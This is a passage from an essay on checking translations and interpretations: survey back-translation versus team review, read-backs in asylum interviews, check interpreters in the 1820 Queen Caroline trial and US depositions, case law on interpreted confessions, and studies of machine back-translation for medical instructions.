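The method still relies on judgement, and Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg advise setting up the meeting so that nobody loses face by accepting criticism. They also describe a cheaper form in which each translator does a different part of the questionnaire. Two translators may then translate the same term differently, and neither choice looks wrong by itself, so someone has to check the whole text for consistency.

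It is unclear whether team translation or back-translation costs more. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg say the full committee method takes a fair amount of time, labour and money, whereas Mohler and colleagues say that team translation costs no more than other approaches. A team costs more than a single translator, but it could well be cheaper than the medical version of back-translation, which also begins with two translators and a reconciliation, then adds two back-translators and a reviewer.

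Behr and Hanke planned an experiment to compare back-translation with team review. They wrote in their slides that researchers need evidence to spread one method, "ideally" team review, so they were not neutral. But they planned to have two people judge the final German texts without knowing which method had produced them. In the finished experiment, both methods started from the same German drafts of questions from an international social survey. The drafts contained 29 problems, of which none remained after team review and 22 remained after back-translation.

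The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of languages and the simplest form of back-translation. The researchers also asked 15 of the questions in a web survey, using both wordings. The answers differed significantly for five, and the researchers could clearly trace only one of these differences to an error that back-translation had missed.

In an earlier experiment, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) tested the two steps separately. They produced four French versions of an English questionnaire on health education, using back-translation, a committee of experts, both or neither, and assigned them at random to patients with chronic illnesses. Bilingual assessors preferred the versions that the committee had worked on, but the patients' answers had similar statistical properties whichever version they received. Both experiments therefore support having people who know the languages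 read the translation, and suggest that many translation errors have little effect on the averages in a survey. That is less reassuring for a consent form or a witness statement, where one sentence can matter a great deal to one person.

Defenders of back-translation reply that its critics attack a version that careful researchers don't use. Tyupa says back-translation is never the only check. In the medical guidelines he describes, it takes up two of ten steps, and the others include trying the questionnaire on patients. *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) discusses the practice of a European cancer research organisation and reports a general consensus in the field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. Some translators on the forums had also seen back-translation expose errors that ordinary review had missed,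 including errors in the original.

These replies justify back-translation as an extra check but not as a substitute for reading the translation. *Forward and back is not enough*, a study of children's sleep questionnaires in Spanish, used both checks. A bilingual member of the research team revised the professional translation to suit the local Mexican American community. A second bilingual member, who had seen neither version, translated the revised items back into English, and a third looked for discrepancies. If the budget covers only one check and the principal can find someone competent whom he trusts, that person should read the translation. Back-translation makes more sense when he trusts neither translator, because he can hire them separately and see for himself whether a large omission or a changed number shows up. Software can now produce the back-translation at almost no cost,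 but, like a human translator, it can hide the errors in a bad translation by smoothing them over.

### Reading the record back to an asylum applicant

Asylum interviews use a spoken form of back-translation. The applicant answers in his own language, the interpreter translates the answers, and an official types them up in the country's language. The interpreter then reads the record aloud in the applicant's language so that he can correct it before he signs.

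Austria's general law on administrative procedure requires officials to show the record to the person they have questioned, or read it to him, unless he waives this. If he raises no objection, the record counts as full proof of what happened in the interview, although he may still try to prove it wrong. The read-back therefore protects the authority as much as the applicant, because an applicant who later says the interpreter misunderstood him has to explain why he approved the record.

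The interpreter who reads the record back is often the one who interpreted the interview. Suppose an Afghan applicant says armed men came to his house in Mizan, a month that begins in late September. The interpreter wrongly believes Mizan begins in late August, so she says "August" and the official types it. When she reads the record back, she turns "August" into "Mizan" again. The applicant hears the month he gave and signs. If he gives the correct date at a later hearing, the authority may accuse him of changing his story.

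This is a worse form of the "full trains" problem. A second translator might have chosen different German words for the English phrase, but an interpreter who misunderstands a word will nearly always reverse her own misunderstanding exactly. She also remembers the interview, so if the official has typed an ambiguous sentence, she knows what the applicant meant and may read out the clear version, just as a helpful back-translator repairs a bad translation.

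The applicant can still catch slips during the read-back. If the interpreter said "thirteen" when she meant "thirty", or the official mistyped a name, she will read out what is on the page and the applicant can object. Suppose a record contains four slips and six misunderstandings that the interpreter still holds. The applicant has a chance to correct only the slips if she does the read-back herself, but all ten errors if it is done by a different interpreter who does not share the misunderstandings.

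Deliberate distortion is even easier to hide. An interpreter who has changed an answer can recite what the applicant really said instead of what is on the page. The official does not understand what she recites, and the applicant cannot read the record to check it. Teach-back in a clinic has the same weakness.

Even an honest interpreter has a reason to dislike the applicant's corrections. She has to pass them on to the official, who may conclude that she made the mistake. In *Interpreting in asylum hearings* (2004), Sonja Pöllabauer analysed recordings of hearings at the Federal Asylum Office in Graz. The interpreters shortened and paraphrased what people said, added explanations, and tried to protect their own and the other participants' reputations. An interpreter who does this during the interview may also shorten a long record when she reads it back, or settle an objection with the applicant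 without telling the official. The applicant may be exhausted by then and may worry that too many corrections will make him look unreliable.

A different interpreter would restore most of the independence, especially if she had not heard the interview and had only the written record. She would have to read "August" as August, and the applicant would notice the error. But the authority would have to pay for a second interpreter and might not find one quickly for a rare language. The applicant may also not want another member of a small exile community to hear his story, although a telephone interpreter in another city would reduce that risk.

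An audio recording is cheaper. European Union law has required authorities to record the interview for asylum applications made since June 2026, so a second interpreter can check just the disputed answer against the recording. But the applicant still has to know that something is in dispute, and if the record sounded correct when it was read back to him, he may not find out until his application is refused.

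## Testing interpreted testimony in court

In a trial, the opposing lawyer can dispute the interpreter's translation while the witness is still in the room. The lawyer can hire a second interpreter to listen for errors, or ask the witness the same question in several ways. If the interpreting took place earlier, at a police station or a border, the lawyer may ask to question the interpreter who did it.

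### Two interpreters at Queen Caroline's trial

In 1820, the British government asked Parliament to dissolve George IV's marriage to Queen Caroline and take away her title, accusing her of adultery with Bartolomeo Pergami, an Italian member of her household. The House of Lords heard witnesses, many of them Italian, much as a court would. The Marchese di Spineto interpreted for the prosecution's witnesses. The Queen's side had its own interpreter, Benetto Cohen, according to Hansard's trial record, *HL Deb 22 August 1820 vol 2 cc837-69*.

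Teodoro Majocchi, a prosecution witness, had worked for the Queen for nearly three years and had sailed home with her from Jaffa. Her lawyer, Henry Brougham, asked whether he had been seasick on the voyage. The interpreter, Spineto, translated the answer as "I am more unwell than well", but the King's attorney general objected that Majocchi had said "always, or almost always". The House ruled that the other sworn interpreter had to settle any such doubt, because nobody else present had the right to interpret.

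Brougham instead asked Spineto for the exact Italian words. Spineto replied that Majocchi had said *sempre*, "always", and had immediately added *le più parti*, which Spineto took to mean "for the most part". Nobody disputed this, and Brougham went on to ask whether illness had kept Majocchi below deck for days, where he could have seen very little. Quoting the original probably worked better than a second rendering from Cohen would have, because it showed why the two men disagreed. A second rendering would only have set Cohen's authority against Spineto's.

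Cohen was more useful when Majocchi said *non mi ricordo*, an answer he repeated so often that it became notorious. Spineto had rendered one reply as "I do not know; I do not remember", and Brougham wanted only the second half. Spineto invited Cohen to correct him, and Cohen confirmed that the phrase meant "I do not remember" and that "I do not know" would be *non so*. Brougham had good reason to insist on this, because a servant who keeps failing to remember where people slept sounds as if he is hiding something, while one who doesn't know may never have had a chance to find out.

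Even the correct rendering left the peers unsure what Majocchi meant. The next day, one of them asked whether *non mi ricordo* meant that he had forgotten an event or that he remembered it had not happened. Majocchi explained that he had no memory of receiving some money and would have said yes if he had, but he did not recollect the contrary either.

The two interpreters also changed places when Spineto told the House that he could not make Majocchi understand a question about whether he had ever spent more than a day and a night below deck. The Lords had Cohen put the question, and Majocchi answered. Cohen continued until the peers doubted his translation of an answer about the room where the Queen bathed. Spineto then translated the answer, and both sides accepted his version. By October, as Hansard's *HL Deb 09 October 1820 vol 3 cc433-56* shows, Brougham was questioning one of his own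 witnesses, Carlo Forti, through Spineto. The Queen's lawyers had apparently come to trust the other side's interpreter, perhaps because they had been able to check him for weeks.

The government won its final vote in the Lords by only nine and dropped the case.

### The check interpreter

A lawyer can still hire a check interpreter to do Cohen's job. She works for one party to a lawsuit, usually the one that did not choose the official interpreter. In the United States, she often works at depositions, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, with a court reporter present but no judge.

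Suppose a Spanish-speaking worker explains how a wrench injured a colleague. He says *se me cayó*, and the official interpreter says, "I dropped it." The check interpreter thinks "it slipped out of my hand" would be fairer, because the Spanish does not suggest that he let go on purpose. She passes a note to the worker's lawyer, who objects before the next question. The check interpreter then states her version aloud so that the court reporter can type it beside the official one. The official interpreter may accept the correction. If she stands by her own wording, a lawyer can ask the worker to describe what his hand was doing, and his answer may make the disputed verb unimportant.

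If the two interpreters still disagree, both versions go in the transcript, and a judge chooses between them later if either side wants to use the answer. At a trial, the judge can hear the interpreters away from the jury and rule immediately. The official interpreter's version normally stands unless the objecting side shows that it is wrong. A judge who doesn't know the language has to rely on the interpreters' reasons, a dictionary or a further question to the witness.

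Like a delegation's own interpreter, the check interpreter has little reason to mention an error that helps her client. She also has some reason to object to an accurate rendering that hurts him. A lawyer can use objections to interrupt an opponent whose questions are going well, a tactic Göring used as a defendant at Nuremberg.

An objection can make a good interpreter less accurate. Spineto once translated one of Majocchi's answers as "I remember it too well", which hints at a guilty or painful memory. When asked about the word, he said that on his oath he would translate it as "very well". He had used "too" only because he thought Brougham had said the day before that the word meant "too". Brougham replied that Spineto had misunderstood him. An interpreter who accepts a lawyer's correction without agreeing with it lets someone who wants to win the case override her own judgement.

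Hiring a check interpreter roughly doubles the cost of interpreting. In the mid-2020s, American federal courts paid certified freelance interpreters a little under $600 for a full day, and private clients may pay more. At $600 a day per interpreter, interpreting for a three-day deposition would cost $3,600 with a check interpreter instead of $1,800. Disputes also add lawyers' fees. If two lawyers each charge $400 an hour, half an hour of argument about a verb costs another $400. This is a lot for a small claim but little in a suit over a serious injury, where fault may depend on one verb.

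### From critic to colleague

Janis Palma, a court interpreter since 1981, describes in NAJIT's *When Your “Check Interpreter” Becomes Your “Team Interpreter”* (2019) how a check interpreter at a deposition became her assistant. The two were friends, and when they met in the lobby, the friend said she would be the check interpreter. Palma replied that she could use the help and asked her to sit close by.

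The case turned out to be about an electrical accident involving ships. Palma, who comes from Puerto Rico, translated "energy" as *energía*, the usual word there. Her friend whispered *corriente*, which suited this witness in South Texas better. The friend also looked up words for "energize" and "de-energize" on a laptop and wrote them down for Palma. The witness probably got clearer questions than he would have if the friend had waited for a chance to object.

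But a party doesn't hire a check interpreter to whisper help. The lawyers might never have learned that Palma needed help with a word, and an English transcript would not have shown it. If the friend had later noticed a serious mistake, she would have had to embarrass a colleague she had worked with all morning. They had been friends since long before the deposition, so either party might have objected if it had known.

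Palma would like it to become normal for the official interpreter and the check interpreter to take turns. She thinks that check interpreters are there to find fault, that using one implies the official interpreter is not good enough, and that lawyers who already pay for two interpreters might as well let them alternate. The parties in her case were splitting the cost of both, so neither would have lost much by it. But a side that suspects the official interpreter of favouring the other side needs a check interpreter who will speak up on the record, and it should tell the check interpreter so before the two interpreters meet.

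### When only the English survives

An error is much harder to repair if nobody challenges it at once. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 August 1820 vol 2 cc869-907*, Brougham reminded Majocchi of his evidence two days earlier that the rest of the Queen's household were "separated" where they slept at Naples. Majocchi now claimed not to remember where they slept. He replied that by "separated" he had meant only that people could not pass between the rooms.

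Brougham told the House that the Italian word had been *lontano*, "far off". If he was right, translating it as "separated" allowed Majocchi to avoid a contradiction, because rooms can be separated without being far apart. Majocchi also heard his earlier answer through Spineto, who presumably had to translate "separated" back into Italian, so Majocchi may have been explaining a word he had never used.

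The solicitor general objected to changing the minutes after the shorthand writer had recorded them and everyone had accepted the translation. The Lords told the interpreter to be as precise as possible. The objection was fair, because if a lawyer can reopen a translation days later, his opponent loses the chance to question the witness about it immediately. Nobody could prove what Majocchi had said on the first day, and Brougham, who was relying on his own memory of one Italian word, had an interest in winning the case.

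American courts often have the same difficulty, since the court reporter normally takes down only the English. Without a recording, an appeal court cannot compare the interpreter's English with the original testimony, as the judges found when they tried to work out what the informer in the Stockton cocaine trial had said. Appeal courts may also hold a party's failure to object at the time against it, although a party without a check interpreter could not have known to object. An audio recording removes most of this problem at very little cost.

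Documents are easier to check than spoken words such as *lontano* because the original remains available. Hansard's *HL Deb 04 September 1820 vol 2 cc1221-66* opens with the lawyers asking two sworn men whether they had compared a paper with the original of a French letter.

### Cross-examining through an interpreter

A lawyer who suspects a witness of lying can ask the same question several times in different words. Brougham did this when he questioned Majocchi about the route between the Queen's room at Naples and Pergami's. He asked Majocchi four times to swear that the only way was through the small room where Majocchi slept. Majocchi said he had seen no other passage but could not swear to it. The fifth time, Brougham asked about someone wishing to go from one room to the other, and Majocchi said there was another passage.

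The change helped the Queen, because it meant that Majocchi could not have seen everyone who used the rooms. But it does not show that he had been lying. All five questions asked him to swear to a negative, and such questions are hard to follow even without an interpreter. Spineto may have put the fifth one more clearly than the others.

Asking a question twice can also make an honest witness look inconsistent. If the lawyer asks every question twice and the interpreter gets 5% of answers wrong at random, nearly one pair of answers in ten will not match, even if the witness always says the same thing. Some of the errors will be too small to matter, but the witness might still seem to contradict himself several times in a long day. A lawyer who wants to rely on a contradiction should therefore ask for the original words of both answers.

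Asking questions out of order helps to reveal a memorised story, because a witness who learned it from start to finish may have trouble starting in the middle. This test can still work through an interpreter. Interpretation may even help, because the witness has to stop every few sentences and cannot recite. But the pauses also give him time to think, especially if he understands the lawyer's language and so hears each question twice.

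A lawyer can test a single word most directly. He can ask the interpreter to repeat it in the original language, and ask the witness what he means by it and what he would have said if he had meant something else. Cohen's contrast between *non mi ricordo* and *non so* was a test of this kind. Spineto also told the House, unprompted, when one of Majocchi's phrases could mean two things, and when Majocchi had said "uniform" but meant a servant's livery. Such explanations make the interpretation somewhat less smooth, but they let the lawyers clear up the ambiguity at once.

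None of these methods works well when the interpreter's misunderstanding affects the questions as well as the answers. An interpreter who wrongly believes that Mizan begins in August, as in the asylum example, will translate "Mizan" as "August" in the answers and "August" as "Mizan" in the questions, so the witness will seem to confirm the wrong month however often the lawyer asks.

The interpreter also decides how much of the lawyer's manner reaches the witness. Brougham asked where Majocchi had been when Pergami did "what you are pleased to call, come out". He meant the sneer to show that he did not believe the story. Spineto said that he could not put it that way and offered to ask about "when he came out", and Brougham had to settle for a milder wording. A less open interpreter would have softened the question without telling Brougham, who would then have judged Majocchi's calm reply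 as if the witness had heard the insult.

### How interpreting changes the witness

The interpreter also affects how believable the witness seems. Shortly before handing over to Cohen, Spineto told the House that Majocchi was "frightened out of his wits" and did not understand the most common words. This may have been true, but no lawyer had asked for his opinion. A peer who believed Spineto had a reason to attribute Majocchi's gaps in memory to fear rather than dishonesty.

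Interpreters can affect how jurors judge a witness even when they convey the facts accurately. In experiments reported in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played recordings of a Spanish-speaking witness and an interpreter to 551 mock jurors. Both English versions contained the same facts, but the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", in only one of them. The listeners rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the polite version.

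The experiment cannot show that politeness changes verdicts, because its participants rated a short recording instead of deciding a case after days of evidence. It does suggest a weakness in the check interpreter's work. She would object to a wrong date, but few check interpreters would interrupt a trial to restore a missing "sir", and a lawyer who did so repeatedly would annoy the jury more than the omissions did.

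### Whose words are they?

Police officers often question a suspect through an interpreter and later tell a jury what the suspect said. An officer who doesn't speak the suspect's language can only repeat the interpreter's English, and the interpreter may not be at the trial.

Two American rules could keep the interpreter's English version of a suspect's words out of evidence. The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using what someone said outside court to prove that it was true, but it lets the prosecution use a defendant's own statements against him. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Whether either rule applies depends on who counts as the speaker of the English words. The officer may repeat them if it is the suspect, but the defence can demand to cross-examine the interpreter if it is her.

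Before the 1970s, American courts often excluded such testimony as hearsay. Most now admit it, and many follow *United States v. Nazemian*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision in a case where the interpreter did not testify. In the later case of Saldana-Sanchez, the District Court of the Virgin Islands' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* explains that *Nazemian* requires courts to decide first who the speaker was. If it was the defendant, she "cannot claim that she was denied the opportunity to confront herself". On this view, the interpreter is a "language conduit" for the defendant's own words.

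Under *Nazemian*, a court decides whether to treat an interpreter as a conduit by looking at which side supplied her, whether she had a motive to mislead, how well she knew the languages, and whether people later acted consistently with the translation. If the interpreter reports that a seller will deliver a package on Friday, and he does, the translation was probably right. But this last test helps little with a confession, which usually describes past events.

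The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Charles* (2013). Manoucheka Charles had arrived in Miami from Haiti with an altered travel document. A border officer questioned her in Haitian Creole through a telephone interpreter. At her trial, the prosecution had to prove that she knew the document was false, and the officer repeated what the interpreter had told him in English.

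The judges reasoned that Charles had spoken only Creole, so the English statements were the interpreter's. An interpreter has to choose words by judging context and idiom, and two competent interpreters may choose differently. Charles therefore had a right to cross-examine her interpreter about those choices. She still lost her appeal, because her lawyer had not objected at trial and the mistake was not obvious enough under existing law to excuse the failure to object.

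*Charles* describes interpreting more accurately. If interpreters were only channels, Brougham would have had no reason to ask about *sempre*. *Criminal Law Incompatible Approaches to Interpreters Translations* (2021), an article on the conflicting decisions, calls translation "an art not a science" in one of its headings. *Charles* also fits better with *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that a judge's belief that an absent witness was reliable cannot replace cross-examination. Xu (2014), in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence*, explains that the factors federal courts use vary but generally aim to ensure that the translation is reliable, and that courts designed the conduit theory for hearsay and gradually extended it to the Sixth Amendment. A test of reliability makes sense under the hearsay rules, but after *Crawford* it is a poor reason to refuse a defendant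 who asks to question a witness.

Defenders of *Nazemian* can reply that *Crawford* matters only if the interpreter is a witness, and many courts have accepted this. The Ninth Circuit kept its rule in *United States v. Orm Hieng* (2012), where an officer had repeated what a suspect said through an interpreter after his arrest (summarised in Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*). As in *Charles*, the defendant had not objected at trial, so the judge had no objection that might have led to calling the interpreter. The Minnesota Supreme Court also held in *State v. Lopez-Ramos* (2019) that an interpreter's translation of a police interview did not raise a confrontation problem, with three justices dissenting. *A Defendant’s Right to Confront His Translated Statements* (Ross, 2014) had already distinguished the Eleventh Circuit from courts that treat an interpreter as a conduit or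 as the defendant's agent.

The two rules put the practical burden on different people. Under *Charles*, the prosecution may have to find an interpreter who worked on a twenty-minute telephone call a year earlier and bring her to court. If the language is rare, she may live on the other side of the country. She will probably remember nothing of the call, since interpreters can forget what was said within days. A defence lawyer could ask about her training, her dialect and whether she tended to summarise, but not about word choices that neither of them can recall.

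Under *Nazemian*, the defendant has to cast doubt on the translation. If nobody recorded the interview, he may have to give up his right to remain silent and testify about what he really said. The jury will then weigh his word against a police officer's. He could also try to call the interpreter, if the police kept a record of who she was.

A recording eases both burdens. The prosecution can have a second interpreter translate the suspect's original words and testify about them, so it doesn't need the first one. The defence can cross-examine a witness about the recording and hire its own interpreter to check it. Following *Charles* is therefore much less burdensome than it first appears, at least for planned interviews.

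Sometimes the officer is also the interpreter. In LexPlug's *United States v. Ulises Lucas-Hernandez*, a summary of another Ninth Circuit case, the court applied the *Nazemian* factors to a witness who had translated the defendant's statements himself. The court considered it "even more critical" to examine the skills of an informal interpreter who is untested and uncertified. The defence can cross-examine such an officer, which meets the main concern in *Charles*. But he has a stake in the case, and nobody else in the room gave an English version that could have contradicted his.

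### After Smith v. Arizona

The reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a case about drug tests, may help defendants who want to question an interpreter. The analyst who had tested the drugs did not testify, and another expert gave his opinion using her notes. The state argued that he had mentioned the notes only to explain his opinion. The Court rejected this argument because, if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the jury is hearing them as evidence of the truth.

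A defence lawyer can make a similar argument about a border officer's testimony. The officer's account helps the prosecution only if the interpreter's implied statement to him, "this is what she said," was true. But a court that follows *Nazemian* can answer that *Smith* involved two people who each made their own statements, whereas the interpreter merely conveyed someone else's. *Smith* did not decide whether interpreters merely convey other people's statements, so it did not resolve the disagreement between *Nazemian* and *Charles*.

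Courts also disagree about whether *Smith* allows an expert to rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it to the jury. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a survey of lower-court decisions in which most courts seem to think that *Smith* forbids this, but some do not. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question fairly soon. A broad ruling would strengthen the case for calling interpreters to testify, although the Court could decide the question without mentioning them.

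### Evidence from translation software

Police officers also use translation software, which no lawyer can cross-examine. In a case decided by a federal judge in Kansas in 2018, a state trooper had used Google Translate during a traffic stop to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, for permission to search the car. The program turned the question into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which literally means "Can I find the car?" The trooper found drugs, but the judge excluded them because the government had not shown that Cruz-Zamora understood what he was agreeing to. Professional interpreters were able to examine the exchange because the stop had been recorded.

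That ruling was about consent to a search. If prosecutors want a jury to read a machine translation of a suspect's messages, the rules for absent human witnesses may not help him keep it out. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker that Google Earth placed automatically was not hearsay, because no person had asserted anything. A court could apply the same reasoning to a translation program. The suspect could not object to the original messages as hearsay, because he wrote them, and no person made the English statements, so his lawyer would have no one to call as a witness. Furman's committee likewise thinks that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to the output of artificial intelligence, because the rule exists to protect cross-examination.

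The committee therefore proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, based on reliability. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, which was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The draft covered machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Such output would have to meet the standards for expert evidence, including sufficient data and reliable methods.

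After the comments, the committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The party using the evidence would have to notify its opponent beforehand. The accompanying note also suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, since jurors will not see anyone cross-examine the machine.

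The revised rule does not mention translation, but it would probably cover an officer who pastes a suspect's messages into an app and reads out the English, because a human translator would have to show that she was qualified. Under the note, courts should ask whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances. A good score on written Spanish would therefore not be enough for spoken Amharic, let alone for slang in a text message about drugs.

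But the definition is open to dispute. At expert panels on 15 October 2026, speakers struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). It would be weak for a prosecutor to argue that a phone translation app is now as ordinary as a calculator, because frequent use does not show that an app is accurate.

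The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek a new round of public comments on the rule yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules. Until they adopt a rule, a lawyer who disputes a machine translation has to use the existing rules on authenticity and expert evidence, or call a human translator to contradict it.

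He can also run the same sentence through the program again, whereas an interpreter who has forgotten the conversation can't repeat the translation. The committee's note suggests that courts ask what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If the maker of an online program has since updated it, reproducing the output may be impossible. In that case, an officer who saved only the English leaves the court in the same position as the Lords with *lontano*, so officers should save the suspect's original words as well.

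## Comparing machine translations

A court or hospital that has kept the original words can have software translate them again within seconds, at almost no cost. This lets someone who reads only one of the two languages check a translation by having software translate it back or by getting a second system's translation of the same text. He can also have a program answer the same questions from the original and the translation and compare the answers, or use a model that scores translation quality.

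Which check a person can use depends partly on which language he reads. A doctor who writes instructions in English for a Spanish-speaking patient can compare her original with a back-translation. The patient can't do this because he doesn't read English, but he can have two systems translate the instructions into Spanish and see where the versions differ. He is then in much the same position as the American delegates in Berlin, who heard two English versions of a Russian speech.

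### One sentence there and back

Suppose the doctor writes, "Take one tablet once a day and finish the course." A poor system leaves "once" untranslated and produces *Tome una tableta once al día y termine el curso*. In Spanish, *once* means eleven, and *curso* usually means a course of study. The patient may think he should take eleven tablets a day and finish his classes.

If the doctor translates the Spanish back into English with the same system, it may again leave "once" unchanged and translate *curso* as "course". She would then get her own sentence back word for word, even though the Spanish is dangerous. A different system may translate *once* as "eleven", which would expose the error. But it will still translate *curso* as "course", because that is the ordinary English translation.

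Back-translating with a different system can help catch errors that the first system would reverse on the way back, but not errors hidden by an ambiguous English word such as "course". A very capable system may also correct mistakes in the text, as human back-translators sometimes do. For example, it may change eleven tablets a day to "once a day" because eleven looks implausible. The doctor can reduce this risk by telling the system to keep any mistakes.

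She can also have the second system translate her English directly. Suppose it produces *una vez al día* and *termine el tratamiento*. She would see that the two Spanish versions differ, and a dictionary would quickly show her that *once* means eleven. But in a ten-page document, two good translations would differ in hundreds of harmless ways, and she would need somebody who knows Spanish to check the differences. She would also miss the problem with *curso* if it appeared in both translations.

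### Whether a clean return means a good translation

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, summarises two decades of debate among researchers about software back-translation. Somers objected in 2005 that a text can return intact even when the outward translation is bad, but Aiken and Park found in 2010 that the quality of round-trip translations correlated with human ratings of the outward translations.

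Early systems often copied words instead of translating them, as with "once". Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that modern systems no longer do this. They sent 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each result with the original and deducted points for errors.

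They also ran a simpler test with one foreign language at a time on three models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each in two variants. The ranking almost matched the one on LMArena, a website where users rate models' answers, with a correlation of 0.94. A further test used sentences chosen to defeat back-translation, such as those with idioms or ambiguous words, and produced much the same ranking as the main test. Models instructed to translate faithfully also tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of correcting it.

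This is fairly good evidence that round trips can rank translation systems, although six variants are a small sample. But the doctor wants to know whether any sentence in her one document is wrong, and a method that ranks systems correctly over hundreds of texts can still miss *curso*.

In the same experiment, results depended heavily on the language. On the three chains of widely used languages, Gemini-3-Flash returned 97% of the texts in acceptable condition. On the two chains that included languages such as Amharic, Hausa, Quechua and Guarani, it returned 59%, and the next best model, Gemma-4-31B, returned 32%. Informal language was also hard, with only 31% of informal texts acceptable across all the models and chains. A garbled return from Amharic should make the doctor cautious, but she can't tell from it whether the outward or the return translation failed.

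### Asking questions of both texts

Reading two similar English texts side by side is tedious, and a reader may miss a small difference that matters. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a program that turns the comparison into questions and answers. GPT-4o first lists the facts in the original sentence, and a second program removes any that the sentence doesn't support. Llama-3 70B then writes questions about those facts, usually three or four per sentence. Google Translate puts the translation back into English. Llama answers each question once from the original and once from the back-translation, and different answers suggest an error.

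For the doctor's sentence, one question might be how often to take the tablet. If the back-translation contains "eleven", the answers differ and she sees the problem. Another might be what the patient should finish, and both answers would be "the course", so the check would miss the error. The method inherits this weakness from back-translation. Ki and her co-authors thought a good system was unlikely to hide errors when translating back and would at worst add new ones, making the check too cautious. That is probably true of most omissions and changed numbers, but not of a word like *curso*.

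The program also had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", so it would be a poor check on an interpreter or system that softens what people say.

The researchers tested the method on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. They simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation according to the program's output. The user decided correctly 75.8% of the time with the best version, 68.9% with a score based on the similarity between the original and the back-translation, and 63.8% and 59.6% with xCOMET and MetricX, two models that score translation quality directly.

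These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. A version that rejected a translation only when more than five answers differed was right 74.2% of the time, though it can't have rejected many, because the program asked an average of 3.4 questions per translation. Most of the translations must have been acceptable, and a user who accepted nearly all of them would have done almost as well as the best version. Lowering the threshold from five differing answers to one reduced accuracy to 42.2%, presumably because harmless differences in wording caused so many false alarms.

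### Scores without back-translation

A quality estimation model scores a translation by comparing it with the original, without translating anything back. Developers train such models on translations that people have rated or corrected. A model could in principle give *termine el curso* a low score, because it compares the English directly with the Spanish. But the doctor can't tell from a single score what is wrong, and one dangerous word in an otherwise good sentence may lower the score only slightly.

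The score also means little until somebody decides what counts as good enough. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used COMET-QE, a model that scores translations from −1 to 1. They set thresholds based on a bilingual physician's judgments of 125 translated sentences. They labelled translations scoring above 0.101 as consistent in meaning with the original and those scoring below 0.072 as missing significant parts, so a difference of 0.03 could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

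The researchers then scored 28 sentences that Google Translate had put into Chinese. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of these translations at least moderately dangerous. COMET-QE gave two of the nine the best label and five the middle one, which described the translation to users as keeping most of the meaning. Only the other two got the worst label.

### Physicians with discharge instructions

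Mehandru's group tested how 65 physicians who spoke English but no Chinese would use such checks. The 28 sentences came from discharge instructions given to emergency patients in San Francisco. The physicians first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then decided again, 30 of them with the label based on COMET-QE's score and 35 with Google Translate's back-translation.

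The researchers published the results for seven of the sentences:

| Sentence (shortened) | Danger of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
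| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive with this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

In the first of these, the English text recommended a week of clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning temporary treatment. A human translation of the Chinese reads "Clonazepam-am-bridge", and the diagnosis had become "seizure of seizure". Even a physician who doesn't know Chinese could suspect an error from a back-translation like that.

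Back-translation was clearly better for catching dangerous errors, but it did not improve the physicians' decisions overall. On a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, their results rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the scores. With back-translation they rose from 7.9 to 8.6, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who saw back-translations were worse than the others at recognising good translations, probably because clumsy English in the back-translations made good Chinese look wrong.

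The physicians also trusted back-translation less, even though it was the more protective check. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their confidence in using it at work at 1.6, compared with 2.6 for the scores. The experiment may have made them more lenient than usual, since they had to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient.

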